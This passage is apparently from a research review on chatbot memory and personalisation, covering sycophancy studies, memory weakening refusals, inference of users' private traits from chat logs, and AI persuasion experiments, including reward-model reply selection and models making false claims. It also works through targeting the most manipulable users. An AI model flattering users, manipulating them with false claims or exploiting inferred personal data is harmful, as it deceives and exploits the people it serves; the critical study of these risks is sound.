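A personal conversation made the models agree more even when it came from someone else, so facts about the user can't fully explain the effect. The models may also have picked up the conversation's social tone, which the technical conversation lacked. A different person's profile had almost no effect, perhaps because a single paragraph carries little of that tone.

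The experiment was a stress test in which the researchers wrote each message for the person in the matching profile. Stored profiles and everyday questions usually fit together less closely, so the average increase could be much smaller in ordinary use.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used real conversations instead. For two weeks, 38 US students used a chatbot as they normally would, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models either a student's full chat history or a memory profile built from it. The models answered ten requests for personal advice, adapted from posts on the Reddit forum that Cheng and colleagues used. In each case, the forum's users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong.

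| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with chat history (points) | Change with memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

In three models, a profile had a much larger effect than the chats behind it, even though it contains less information. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instructions explain the difference, because the prompt with the profile included an instruction to personalise the answer and the prompt with the chat history didn't. Such an instruction may lead a model to side with the user. Giving models the same profile with and without the instruction would test this.

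The results for Llama are less certain than the rest. Long contexts sometimes made it produce gibberish, and the researchers had to leave out 38% of the students' histories. GPT-4o judged all the answers and matched the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

Unrelated text also raised agreement in some models. When Jain and colleagues replaced the students' chats with artificial ones about facts and writing, sycophancy rose by 5 points in GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama. But in the Meta study, a long technical conversation slightly reduced agreement. The kind of text and the choice of models may both matter. Some of the apparent effect of personal data may come from having any earlier conversation in the context.

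The students also compared explanations of ten policy issues written with and without their chat history. The history alone didn't bring the explanations closer to their views. But when the model had inferred a student's politics very accurately, its explanations moved towards that student's views by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. A model can therefore take a user's side in a personal conflict with little information about the user, but it can adopt the user's political outlook only if it has correctly inferred it.

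### Weaker refusals

Memory can also make a model more likely to help with something it should refuse. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, gave five models harmless personal histories through five memory systems, then sent them harmful requests. Every model complied more often with each memory system than without memory. GPT-4o, for example, complied with 14.5% of the requests without memory and between 24.5% and 29.3% with it.

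Guo and colleagues argue that an ordinary personal history makes an innocent reading of a harmful request seem more plausible. The memories in their tests were benign and nobody had planted them, so defences against tampering with memory wouldn't solve the problem. Adding a step that checked whether personal details were making a request look legitimate reduced the effect. The tests used prepared histories and an automated judge, so they don't measure how often this happens with real users.

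### Five days of relationship advice

Changes in a model's answers matter most if they change the people who read them. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, looked for such changes in a Google DeepMind trial with 992 participants. Each person talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days, on assigned topics such as setting boundaries or planning a difficult conversation. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three groups:

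- In the memory group, the chatbot received a growing summary of the participant's earlier sessions.
- In the survey group, it received a profile based on a long questionnaire about the participant's life, personality and values.
- In the control group, it received no information from outside the current session.

Participants in the memory and survey-profile groups clearly noticed the personalisation, but it didn't make them feel closer to the chatbot than participants who had neither. Closeness rose with each session in all three groups, and the averages were nearly identical, at 4.18 with memory, 4.22 with the survey profile and 4.16 with neither.

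Personalisation also did not make people more likely to rely on bad suggestions. After the last session, the chatbot proposed unusual uses for a household item, some of them impossible. Participants in all three groups accepted similar numbers of the impossible ones. They reported similar intimacy in their conversations and similar regret about what they had shared.

The researchers had preregistered these outcomes, committing to test them before the trial began, and they corrected the results for the number of tests. Only one preregistered difference between the groups remained statistically significant after the correction. Compared with the control group, people in the survey group ended the trial more comfortable asking human experts for advice, though this result came from a different analysis from the one originally planned.

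The other differences are exploratory, and the researchers didn't correct them for the number of tests. Among 20 such comparisons with no real effects, about one would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level by chance.

In an exploratory analysis, both personalised groups reported lower uptake of advice than the control group after the first session, by 0.34 points with memory and 0.39 with the survey profile. Uptake then rose in all groups, and fastest in the survey group. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may have disliked a chatbot that seemed to know them too soon. That might explain the survey group's result, but on the first day the memory group's chatbot had no earlier conversations to draw on.

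A better explanation, given in a footnote to the paper, is that the chatbots in both personalised groups received instructions that the control group's chatbot didn't. They were told that "very few of your responses should be generic". They were also told to match the user's tone and avoid exaggerating problems, neither of which appears in the published control instructions. The wording of the prompt could therefore have lowered uptake even if the personal data had no effect.

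The result on disclosure is more consistent with an effect of memory. The researchers counted the pieces of personal information that participants revealed in their messages. The count rose by about 0.16 per session in the control group and 0.25 in the memory group, a significant difference before any correction (p = 0.011). The average over all sessions was 3.34 with memory and 3.04 without, which narrowly missed significance. People in the memory group may have revealed more without noticing, since they didn't describe their conversations as more intimate. Another trial would need to preregister this outcome before anyone could rely on it.

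### Four weeks of daily conversation

A longer trial at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford also found few effects of memory. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, recruited 2,028 UK adults, who talked to a version of Llama for five to ten minutes every weekday. For half of them, the chatbot's prompt included summaries of their earlier conversations. The researchers also varied the topic and how strongly the chatbot's replies encouraged a relationship. They controlled the replies by adding a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal activity, which made it warmer or colder without changing the prompt.

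People could easily tell whether the chatbot had memory. When asked if it seemed to remember earlier conversations, they gave an average of 83.6 out of 100 with memory and 33.0 without. But memory had much less effect than warmth on what they thought of the chatbot:

| Outcome (0–100) | Effect of memory | Effect of a warm chatbot, compared with a cold one |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | not significant | +7.4 |
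| Likeable | not significant | +5.4 |
| Helpful | not significant | not significant |
| More like a friend than a tool | +3.0 | +14.5 |
| AI seems conscious | +4.5 | +11.0 |

Memory had no detectable effect on emotional health or on loneliness and social connection. Warmth didn't improve these either, although it made people sadder when the week's conversations ended and more interested in future AI companionship. Among people whose chatbot had no memory, warm chatbots also seemed more personalised, by 13 points. Some of the intimacy that people attribute to being remembered may therefore come from the chatbot's warmth.

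### Why people changed less than answers

The experiments on answers and the trials on people can both be right, partly because most answers don't change. In the Meta study, a matching profile added about 7 cases of inappropriate agreement per 100 messages designed to provoke it. In the live experiment by Cheng and colleagues, people who talked to an agreeable chatbot felt about one point more in the right, on a seven-point scale, than people who talked to a critical one. If memory switched the chatbot from critical to agreeable in 7% of conversations, the average effect would be only 0.07 points. Akbulut and colleagues planned their trial to detect effects of 0.3 standard deviations, which would normally be several times larger.

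The trials' main outcomes also mostly measured how participants felt about the chatbot, themselves and seeking advice, not whether sycophancy had left them with a false belief or a one-sided view of an argument. Someone could act on worse advice and still give the same ratings for closeness, regret and wellbeing. A more direct test would compare the advice itself between groups and ask participants later how the conflict turned out.

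The chatbots in the control groups also had personal information to work with. A person can say a great deal about a difficult relationship in 15 minutes, and all of it stays in the context until the session ends. The trials therefore measured the effect of adding older information to what the user had just said. The assigned topics probably also made the stored details relevant more often than in everyday use, where consecutive questions may be unrelated.

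Five days are too few to show how such effects develop. In the four-week trial, a warm chatbot's lead in engagement over a cold one shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. Participants' sadness about the week's conversations ending increased mainly in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access. A five-day study would have recorded most of the initial appeal and missed both changes. Effects of memory could grow or fade in the same way, and even a four-week trial can't rule out dependence that takes months to build.

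By the last day of Google's trial, the chatbot had a summary of only four earlier conversations, all from the same week and about relationships. A commercial chatbot may have years of material on many subjects, including facts that are no longer true. Average results can also hide serious effects on a few vulnerable people, especially in a trial with about 330 people per group.

Neither chatbot was designed to profit from what it learned. The null results are therefore evidence about memory in chatbots designed to help users, but little evidence about memory in chatbots designed to sell them something. If people do reveal more to a chatbot with memory, the consequences may also come long after the conversation, because the company can keep the details and later use them for whatever purpose it chooses.

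## Inferring and predicting an individual from conversations

What a company can do with a user's conversations depends on how much it can work out from them. A system might infer from a user's chats that she has a child, even if she never mentioned one. It might also predict that she will choose the shorter of two answers, or whether a hint about children's health would make her buy a new kettle. A system can be good at one of these tasks and poor at the others.

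### What ChatGPT wrote down

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed the ChatGPT histories of 80 users, who had used their right under EU law to request a copy of their data and then donated it. ChatGPT had saved 2,050 memories across 65 of these users. Only 4% of the memories followed a message with a request such as "remember" or "store", and ChatGPT created the rest unprompted.

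The researchers used GPT-4o to classify the entries. It labelled 28% as containing personal data as EU law defines it, and 7% as containing data in the specially protected categories, most often about health. OpenAI's policy is that ChatGPT shouldn't save sensitive information unless the user asks, yet 54% of participants had at least one entry in a protected category. These figures are approximate, because the researchers agreed with only 74% of the GPT-4o labels they checked.

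GPT-4o also found psychological information in 52% of the entries, such as a user's fear of failure in major career decisions. But the category includes ordinary preferences and goals, which appeared in 73% of the psychological entries, so a note that Ana wants short answers would probably count.

Most entries recorded what users had said. Dash and colleagues describe 84% as directly grounded in the user's own text, but this figure measures shared words and also counts matches with earlier memories. When they used GPT-4o to compare meaning instead, it classified 77% as restating or paraphrasing the user, 14% as following logically from what the user said, and 9% as having weak or no support. For example, when one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT saved the note "User likes Nirvana."

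ChatGPT wrote these notes during conversations. OpenAI has since moved to background summaries, which combine information from many chats and so create more opportunity to infer things that no single message states. The share of inferred material may now be higher.

### Guessing what a user didn't say

Research on inference with large language models began with public posts. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) give the example of a commuter who complained about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where hook turns are common. The researchers tested nine models on 520 Reddit profiles, asking them to infer eight attributes, including age, income and location. The best model was correct 85% of the time on its first guess and 95% within three guesses, at about a hundredth of the cost of human readers.

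However, the researchers had worked out the correct answers themselves by reading the Reddit users' profiles, which came from forums likely to reveal personal details. The test therefore shows that a model can cheaply do the work of a human investigator, but it doesn't measure how much an average person's writing reveals, because it leaves out facts that no reader could find.

Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, ran a better test using the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who also stated their age, gender and country. They used a Llama model to remove messages in which users directly stated details such as their age, gender or religion. They then used the same model to predict the missing details from the remaining messages.

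The table compares its success with that of the simplest strategy, assigning everyone the most common answer. The percentages are calculated from the published results for each group.

| Attribute | Most common answer for everyone | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 43% | 81% |
| Gender | 66% | 76% |
| Age, in four brackets | 40% | 52% |

Country was the easiest to infer, partly because most Brazilians write in Portuguese. The filter focused on facts such as age and religion, so references to local places or prices may have passed through it and helped. For gender and age, the gain over the simplest strategy was only 10 to 12 percentage points.

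The model was much more accurate for some groups than for others. It identified 89% of the men but only half of the women. It mistook 165 of the 360 women for men, often because they asked about technical subjects such as Linux. It also placed many Nigerians and Pakistanis in the US or UK because they wrote fluent English or had technical skills, and it didn't correctly identify the age group of any of the 59 people aged 45 or over. A company using these guesses would learn most about people who fit the model's stereotypes and be wrong about many of the others.

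For 212 of the Indian participants, Zaman and Garimella also had Google and YouTube histories. On a scale where 1 is perfect, ChatGPT logs best predicted education (0.78) and voting preference (0.52, still a low score), while search histories were better for religion (0.83) and income (0.62). Chat logs therefore reveal about as much as the records that advertisers have long used, though not always about the same traits.

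Conversations about personal problems may reveal more. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) had Claude play 240 people based on profiles from a US health survey and discuss their troubles with a chatbot. From the conversation alone, another model could recover 33% to 41% of the 21 facts in a profile. Its first guess at those facts was right 76.5% of the time. The simulated users were told to keep personal details private, and they disclosed about as much overall as people in real counselling transcripts. But they were also told to let a distress score guide their mood, and real people may show distress less clearly.

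### Predicting opinions and choices

It is hard to predict what someone will choose from their age and country alone. Besides their trial with real people, Kirk and colleagues ran a simulated version of PRISM-X in which GPT-4o played each participant. The model received the person's demographic details, values and written instructions for chatbots, then ranked the same four chatbots.

The researchers measured agreement by comparing the two rankings pair by pair. With four chatbots there are six pairs, and the score is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, with the result divided by six. Identical rankings score 1 and random ones average 0.

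| Who produced the ranking | Agreement with the participant's ranking | Same favourite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, after its own conversations with the chatbots | 0.11 | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o, after reading the participant's conversations | 0.22 | 40.1% |
| The participant, from their own ratings | 0.57 | 68.8% |

A score of 0.22 means that the simulated user ordered about 61% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% by chance. The participants themselves managed only about 79%, because their ratings and rankings from the same session didn't fully agree. Some choices are unpredictable because people hardly have a preference, but GPT-4o was still far below the 79% that participants reached.

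Better information about a person can improve such predictions considerably. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interview 1,052 US adults for about two hours each about their life stories and views on society. The latest version of the study used Claude Opus 5.5 to predict each person's answers to 150 questions from a large social survey.

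| Basis of the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Demographic facts barely improved predictions of a person's answers. An interview with the person closed half the gap between the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer and the rate at which people repeated their own answers. Combining the interview with survey answers closed two thirds of the gap. A smaller model reached 75.2% accuracy after training on other participants' answers to the same questions.

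With a random fifth of the interview transcript, about 1,300 words, accuracy was still 67.1%. A bullet-point summary gave 68.7%, so most of the useful information was in what people said rather than how they said it. A chatbot's memory could hold such a summary. But Park and colleagues' interviewer asked people about their families, work and politics, whereas someone's chat history may consist mostly of requests for help with things like spreadsheet formulas.

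The interviews also didn't help predict decisions about real money. Participants played five economic games, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. Simulations that used the interviews predicted these choices no better than assuming that everyone would make the average choice. The models predicted that people would act in their own financial interest more than they did.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, by Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), is even less encouraging. The researchers built a simulation of each person, called a digital twin, from their answers to more than 500 questions on personality, thinking skills and economic preferences. They then ran 19 new studies in which people and their twins answered the same questions, for example about sharing a news article or applying for a job. The accuracy score in the table is 1 minus the average distance between a person's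 answer and their twin's, as a share of the scale. The correlation measures how well the twins' answers track the differences between people.

| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| Demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.00 |

A high accuracy score can be misleading. In the first column, a model given no information about a person scores 0.734, because most people give fairly ordinary answers.

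One of the two measures can also improve while the other stays the same. Suppose two people of similar background rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model with only demographic facts predicts 3 for both, so it is off by 1 each time and doesn't distinguish between them. A twin model that predicts 3 and 5 is also off by 1 each time, but it correctly identifies who feels less in control. Getting the order right would be enough for a company that wants to find the most anxious users.

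Newer models didn't solve the problem. Peng and colleagues also tried several others, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the highest correlation with any set-up was 0.23. The twins' answers varied less than people's in 94% of comparisons, and on average they were closer to the model's generic answer than to that of the person being simulated.

In Park's study, by contrast, simulations with both interview and survey data matched the real person more often than the generic answer did. The most likely explanation is that Park's interviews covered many of the same topics as the survey, whereas the twins had to predict reactions to material unlike anything in their profiles. The interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave a basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. A chatbot can probably use someone's views on religion to predict their answer to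 a question about prayer, but those views may be little help in predicting which job advertisement they will respond to.

### Why groups are easier

GPT-4o predicted individual participants in PRISM-X poorly, but its overall results looked excellent. When Kirk and colleagues combined the rankings of all the simulated users, the chatbots' estimated popularity correlated at 0.98 to 0.99 with the real figures. With only four chatbots, though, a high correlation is fairly easy to get. The simulated users given the real conversations reversed the top two chatbots, which would have led to the wrong conclusion about whether the personal model beat the pooled one.

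Group predictions can succeed because individual errors cancel out. Suppose that 60% of people prefer chatbot A and 40% prefer B. A simulator that knows these shares but nothing about any individual could assign A to a random 60% of people and B to the rest. Its overall result would be exactly right, but it would match only 52% of individuals:

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

Assigning A to everyone would match more individuals (60%) but get the overall result badly wrong. Accurate predictions about groups are therefore no evidence of insight into any individual, and a model can make them without personal data. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that predicts how groups answer surveys without interviews or individual records. On questions held back from training, about 4.5% of the predicted answers would have to change to match the real distribution.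 Using the national figure for every group would raise this to 5.6%, so much of the accuracy comes from the groups being similar.

Models can also predict which experiments will influence people most. Park and colleagues ran five published experiments on both participants and simulations. The simulations with interview and survey data exaggerated the effects about fivefold, but the simulated and real effect sizes had a correlation of 0.92. Simulations based on a short paragraph by each participant had a similar correlation. Five experiments are very few, and the models' training data may have included descriptions of them. Peng and colleagues' twins, for example, tended strongly to accept the default option in a classic experiment but not in a new one.

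### Predicting a change of mind

Shen and colleagues also tested whether models could predict a change of mind, using their 1,035 conversations in which GPT-4o sometimes pursued a hidden aim. They gave four models a conversation, the belief it concerned and the participant's initial rating of that belief, and asked them to predict the participant's rating afterwards.

The predicted and actual changes had correlations of 0.38 to 0.46. GPT-4o did best, with an average error of 14 points on the 100-point scale. By a measure that gives large errors more weight, its typical error was 20 points, compared with about 22 for predicting the average change for everyone. Some of the correlation may come from the initial rating, since a person who starts at 95 has much more room to move down than up.

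Adding the participant's demographic details and personality scores mostly made no difference. GPT-4o's correlation fell from 0.460 to 0.453, and only DeepSeek's improved noticeably, from 0.384 to 0.424. The conversation was evidently more informative than the profile, but it included the participant's replies, in which many people say whether they are convinced. The models were recognising whether an attempt at influence had worked, which is easier than choosing in advance an approach that will work.

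### Which prediction a manipulator needs

A manipulator who sends everyone the same message only needs to predict how the group will respond. Suppose that among 100 chatbot users, a false hint about children's health would sell a kettle to 6, a false claim that stock is running out would sell one to 4 others, and the remaining 90 wouldn't buy one after either message. Sending everyone the health hint sells 6 kettles without the seller having to know anything about any particular user.

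With perfect predictions, choosing a message for each person could make 10 sales. A system that chose correctly 61% of the time, about as often as GPT-4o correctly ordered pairs of chatbots after reading people's conversations, would average 6.1. At 56%, GPT-4o's success rate without those conversations, the system would average 5.6, fewer than if it sent everyone the best general message. A careful system would avoid this loss by departing from that message only when it was confident. The gain from personal data also depends on how much people differ in what persuades them, and disappears if the same message works best on everyone.

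Weak predictions are more useful for choosing whom to target than for judging one person. Suppose a company could predict how easily users are manipulated with a correlation of 0.20, about as well as the digital twins predicted people's answers. If both the predictions and the trait followed a bell curve, and the company picked the tenth of users with the highest scores, about 17% of them would be among the most easily manipulated tenth, compared with 10% in a random selection. About five in six of those picked would not belong in that group, so the scores would be a poor basis for any judgement about Ana, but targeting could be profitable across millions of users if each attempt cost almost nothing.

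A chatbot may also be able to manipulate someone without predicting much. Ana told it that she worries about her son, and most of the memories in Dash and colleagues' study were also things users had said. The chatbot can also try a hint, read her reply and change its approach. In Shen and colleagues' conversations, such replies helped make belief change partly predictable.

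## Whether personal data makes AI persuasion stronger

A chatbot can change people's minds without knowing anything about them beforehand. In the largest set of trials, a conversation with an unpersonalised model moved political opinions by about 8.5 points on a 100-point scale. Personal data makes AI persuasion stronger only if the same model moves people further with the data than without it. Several experiments cited on this question made a different comparison.

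### The comparison that isolates personal data

Suppose researchers want to know whether a profile of each customer would help a chatbot sell kettles. They randomly divide volunteers into three groups. The first hears no sales pitch, the second talks to the chatbot, and the third talks to the same chatbot with the volunteer's profile in its prompt. Willingness to buy then averages 30, 38 and 39 out of 100 in the three groups. The chatbot raised willingness to buy by 8 points without the profile and 9 points with it, so personal data added only 1 point. The researchers could add a fourth group, whose chatbot receives someone else's profile, to test whether the details have to be right.

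A gain of 1 point is easy to miss because people's answers differ so much anyway. Researchers usually calculate the number of people they need in each group as

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (SD / difference)²

SD is the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around the average. The 1.96 keeps the risk of mistaking chance for a real effect at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% probability of detecting an effect that exists. With an SD of 25, detecting a 1-point difference requires 9,800 people per group (2 × 7.84 × 625). A 5-point difference requires 392 per group, and a half-point difference requires 39,200.

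Studies need fewer people if they also measure opinions before the conversation, because researchers can then remove much of the variation that existed from the start. If opinions before and after have a correlation of 0.8, detecting a 1-point difference requires about 3,500 people per group.

Small trials can miss a real gain or exaggerate it. With 150 people per group and a standard deviation of 25 points, a difference has to reach about 5.7 points to be statistically significant. If the true gain is 1 point, most trials of this size will produce no significant result, and the few significant results will exaggerate the gain at least fivefold.

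### Ads matched to personality

Much of the evidence that personal data makes AI persuasion stronger comes from marketing. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) ran seven experiments with 1,788 participants in total. They had OpenAI models write messages tailored to different kinds of people, such as one iPhone ad for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and another for someone "reserved and quiet". Participants took a personality test and judged the ads. The more extraverted they were, the more they favoured the ad written for extraverts. Across all the traits, products and political appeals, 30 of 33 effects went in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant.

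Most of these tests compared people's reactions to messages written for different personalities. An extravert may prefer the ad for extraverts because it suits her or because the ad for introverts puts her off. A company that knows nothing about her would send its ordinary ad rather than one for introverts, so the ordinary ad is the right comparison.

Only the last experiment made that comparison. Matz and colleagues invited back 297 people whose personality scores they already had and picked each person's most unusual trait out of three. ChatGPT then wrote ads tailored to that trait for a weekend in Rome and for Nike sneakers. Participants also saw an ordinary ad for each product. The table compares people who saw the personalised ad first with those who saw the ordinary one first.

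| Product | Gain in rated effectiveness (1–7) | Gain in the most people would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Weekend in Rome | +0.43 | +$117 |
| Sneakers | +0.17, not significant | +$5, not significant |

The $117 gain is large but uncertain. Converting the published confidence interval into dollars gives a range of roughly $5 to $230. When the researchers instead compared each person's answers to both Rome ads, the gain was $58. Participants named these prices by moving a slider that went up to $2,000, and nobody had to pay for a trip.

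The personalised ads may also have differed from the ordinary ones in ways unrelated to personality. The three personalised Rome ads printed in the paper have about 95 to 120 words, while the ordinary one has about 70. A longer ad mentions more reasons to go. Giving some participants an ad written for somebody else's personality would have helped separate the effect of matching the ad to the participant's personality from that of the extra detail.

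An earlier experiment in the series, with 471 participants, tested whether disclosure protects people. Some learned that an AI had written the ads, and others also learned that it had tailored them to different personalities. Neither disclosure significantly weakened people's preference for ads that matched their own traits.

### Debates with GPT-4

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4, when given personal data about its opponents, had 81% higher odds of increasing their agreement than human debaters without that data. This is the most widely quoted figure in the field, but it is misquoted as the effect of personal data alone.

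The researchers had 900 people hold ten-minute online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person argued an assigned side against either GPT-4 or another participant. In half the debates, the opponent received six facts about the person: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

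Compared with a human opponent who had no information, GPT-4 with the six facts had 81.2% higher odds of producing greater agreement with its side. That comparison changes two things at once, since it replaces a human with GPT-4 and also adds personal data. GPT-4 without the facts already had 21.9% higher odds than the human, although this difference wasn't significant. Dividing one ratio by the other leaves the contribution of the data:

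1.812 / 1.219 = 1.49

Personal data therefore raised GPT-4's odds by about 49%. The original article reported this difference as statistically significant (p = 0.04) because of a calculation error. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) gives the corrected result as p = 0.07, with a confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. In a head-to-head comparison, excluding ties, GPT-4 with the data would be more persuasive than GPT-4 without it about 60% of the time (confidence interval 49% to 69%).

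This range includes both no benefit and a very large one, and 150 debates for each version of GPT-4 were too few to tell which is right. The study therefore gives weak evidence, but only in favour of an advantage. Human debaters got no detectable benefit from the same six facts.

The misreading has affected later work. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) presents the 81.2% as a comparison with a persuader who lacks personal data, and treats the value of personalisation as settled. The study personalises the text from every model it tests, so it can compare the models but cannot measure what the personal data contributed.

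### Political messages with and without a profile

A much larger experiment found no advantage from personalisation. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write 200-word messages for 8,587 Americans, each on one of four political issues. Some participants got a message written without any information about them. Others got one based on one to nine facts about them, such as their age, occupation, religion and party. Another group got messages based on false facts about them.

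The table shows how many points each kind of message moved opinion, compared with a group that read nothing.

| Issue | No profile | Correct profile | Wrong profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 |

On average, messages with a correct profile did slightly worse than messages without one, but the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.226). Based on that p-value, the profile's true effect probably lies between a loss of 3.6 points and a gain of 0.9. Each additional fact given to GPT-4 was associated with a gain of 0.13 points, which was also not significant.

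This makes a large benefit unlikely for messages of this kind, but a small one is still possible. Only 16% of the participants, or about 340 per issue, were in the group without a profile, so the study was less precise than its total size suggests.

The tailoring may also have been too slight or too poorly done to work. Readers of a tailored message were only 4.3 percentage points more likely than readers of the untailored one to say it would appeal most to someone "somewhat similar" to themselves. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have misjudged what different groups believe, or reduced them to stereotypes that put readers off. This would fit the PRISM-X result, in which people liked a model's answers less when its prompt described who they were.

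Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, reached a similar result in two experiments, one on immigration with 1,862 participants and one on school education with 1,819. GPT-4 tried to change each participant's position with a generic message, a message based on their survey answers, or one of two kinds of six-turn conversation. All four approaches moved opinions by about 2.5 to 4 points on average, but neither tailoring nor conversation was clearly better than the generic message. The researchers calculated that the experiments could reliably detect differences of 2 points or more, so they could have missed it if tailoring made the messages a quarter more persuasive, a gain of at most about 1 point.

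### A small gain in the largest trials

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and several universities ran trials large enough to detect such a gain. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults discuss politics with one of 19 models for an average of nine minutes. The models argued for positions on 707 issues, and participants rated their agreement before and after the conversation.

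The researchers tested three ways of using personal data:

- They put the participant's initial opinion, and the participant's own explanation of it, in the model's prompt.
- They fine-tuned models on earlier conversations together with those opinions and explanations and nine demographic and political facts about each person.
- They trained a reward model to use all this information when choosing the reply most likely to persuade the person.

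Personal data increased persuasion by an average of 0.43 points across all methods and trials (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). No method added more than 1 point in any trial. In the version accepted by *Science*, Hackenburg and colleagues report an effect of 8.5 points without personal data, so personal data made persuasion about 5% stronger.

This is good evidence that personal data can help a little. A simple comparison of two groups that doesn't use people's opinions from before the conversation would need about 53,000 people per group to detect a gain of 0.43 points. If the advantage is this small, it is therefore unsurprising that smaller studies have not found it.

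Other changes to the chatbot mattered more:

| Change | Gain (points) | Effect before the change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding personal data | +0.43 | 8.5 |
| Choosing replies with a persuasion reward model, commercial models | +0.63 | 9.8 |
| Ten times more computation in training (projected) | +1.59 | 10.6 |
| Instructing the model to argue with facts and evidence | +2.29 | 8.3 |
| Choosing replies with a persuasion reward model, open models | +2.32 | 7.3 |
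| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | +3.50 | 8.6 |
| Having a conversation instead of sending one message (GPT-4.5) | +3.60 | 6.9 |

Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o as a persuasion reward model, using 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would move the other person's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. With this method, a small open model with 8 billion parameters became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. For open models, learning from thousands of other people's reactions increased persuasiveness about five times as much as having information about the person in the conversation. For commercial models, the two gains were similar. The researchers suggest that commercial models' replies varied less, so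 the reward model had less to choose from.

Fine-tuning open models to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations didn't make them significantly more persuasive. The reward model worked better because it could score each possible reply in the context of the current conversation. This also adapts to the individual, but it relies on what the person has just said and needs no stored profile.

### Facts, true and false

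The most persuasive models in these trials made many factual claims. Across the eight strategies that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, each additional checkable claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. Strategies taken from psychology, such as appealing to the other person's moral values, did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as possible.

Many of the claims were wrong. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims may be a side effect of making so many claims, rather than the reason people changed their minds. Telling a large open model to invent information made it slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. Someone who adopts a position because of a false statistic has still been deceived, and a chatbot can do this without any personal data.

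Later evidence suggests that the benefit of arguing with facts depends on the model. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven leading models from 2025 on 19,145 people. In their first trial, the same instruction to argue with facts produced no overall gain. It reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points and hardly changed Claude Sonnet 4's. These figures are based on the share of people who took the model's side, so they aren't comparable with average movements on a 100-point scale.

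The trial also shows that chatbots can be highly persuasive without a profile of the user. Conversations with four models raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college fees by 20.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a video of a human advocate. The chatbots typically gave participants over 600 words across seven turns, while the video lasted a minute at most, so the advantage may come from length and format rather than better arguments. In either case, a campaign could persuade people more with a chatbot than with a video, without collecting data on them.

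### Donations in place of opinions

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) measured donations, because people can change their opinions in a survey without giving anything up. Participants in two experiments (658 and 642 people) received a ten-cent bonus that they could keep or divide among six cancer charities. Each charity appealed for donations in a short social media post. GPT-4.5 wrote half the posts and people wrote the other half. Some posts were generic, some were tailored to the participant's age group, gender, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to a different kind of person.

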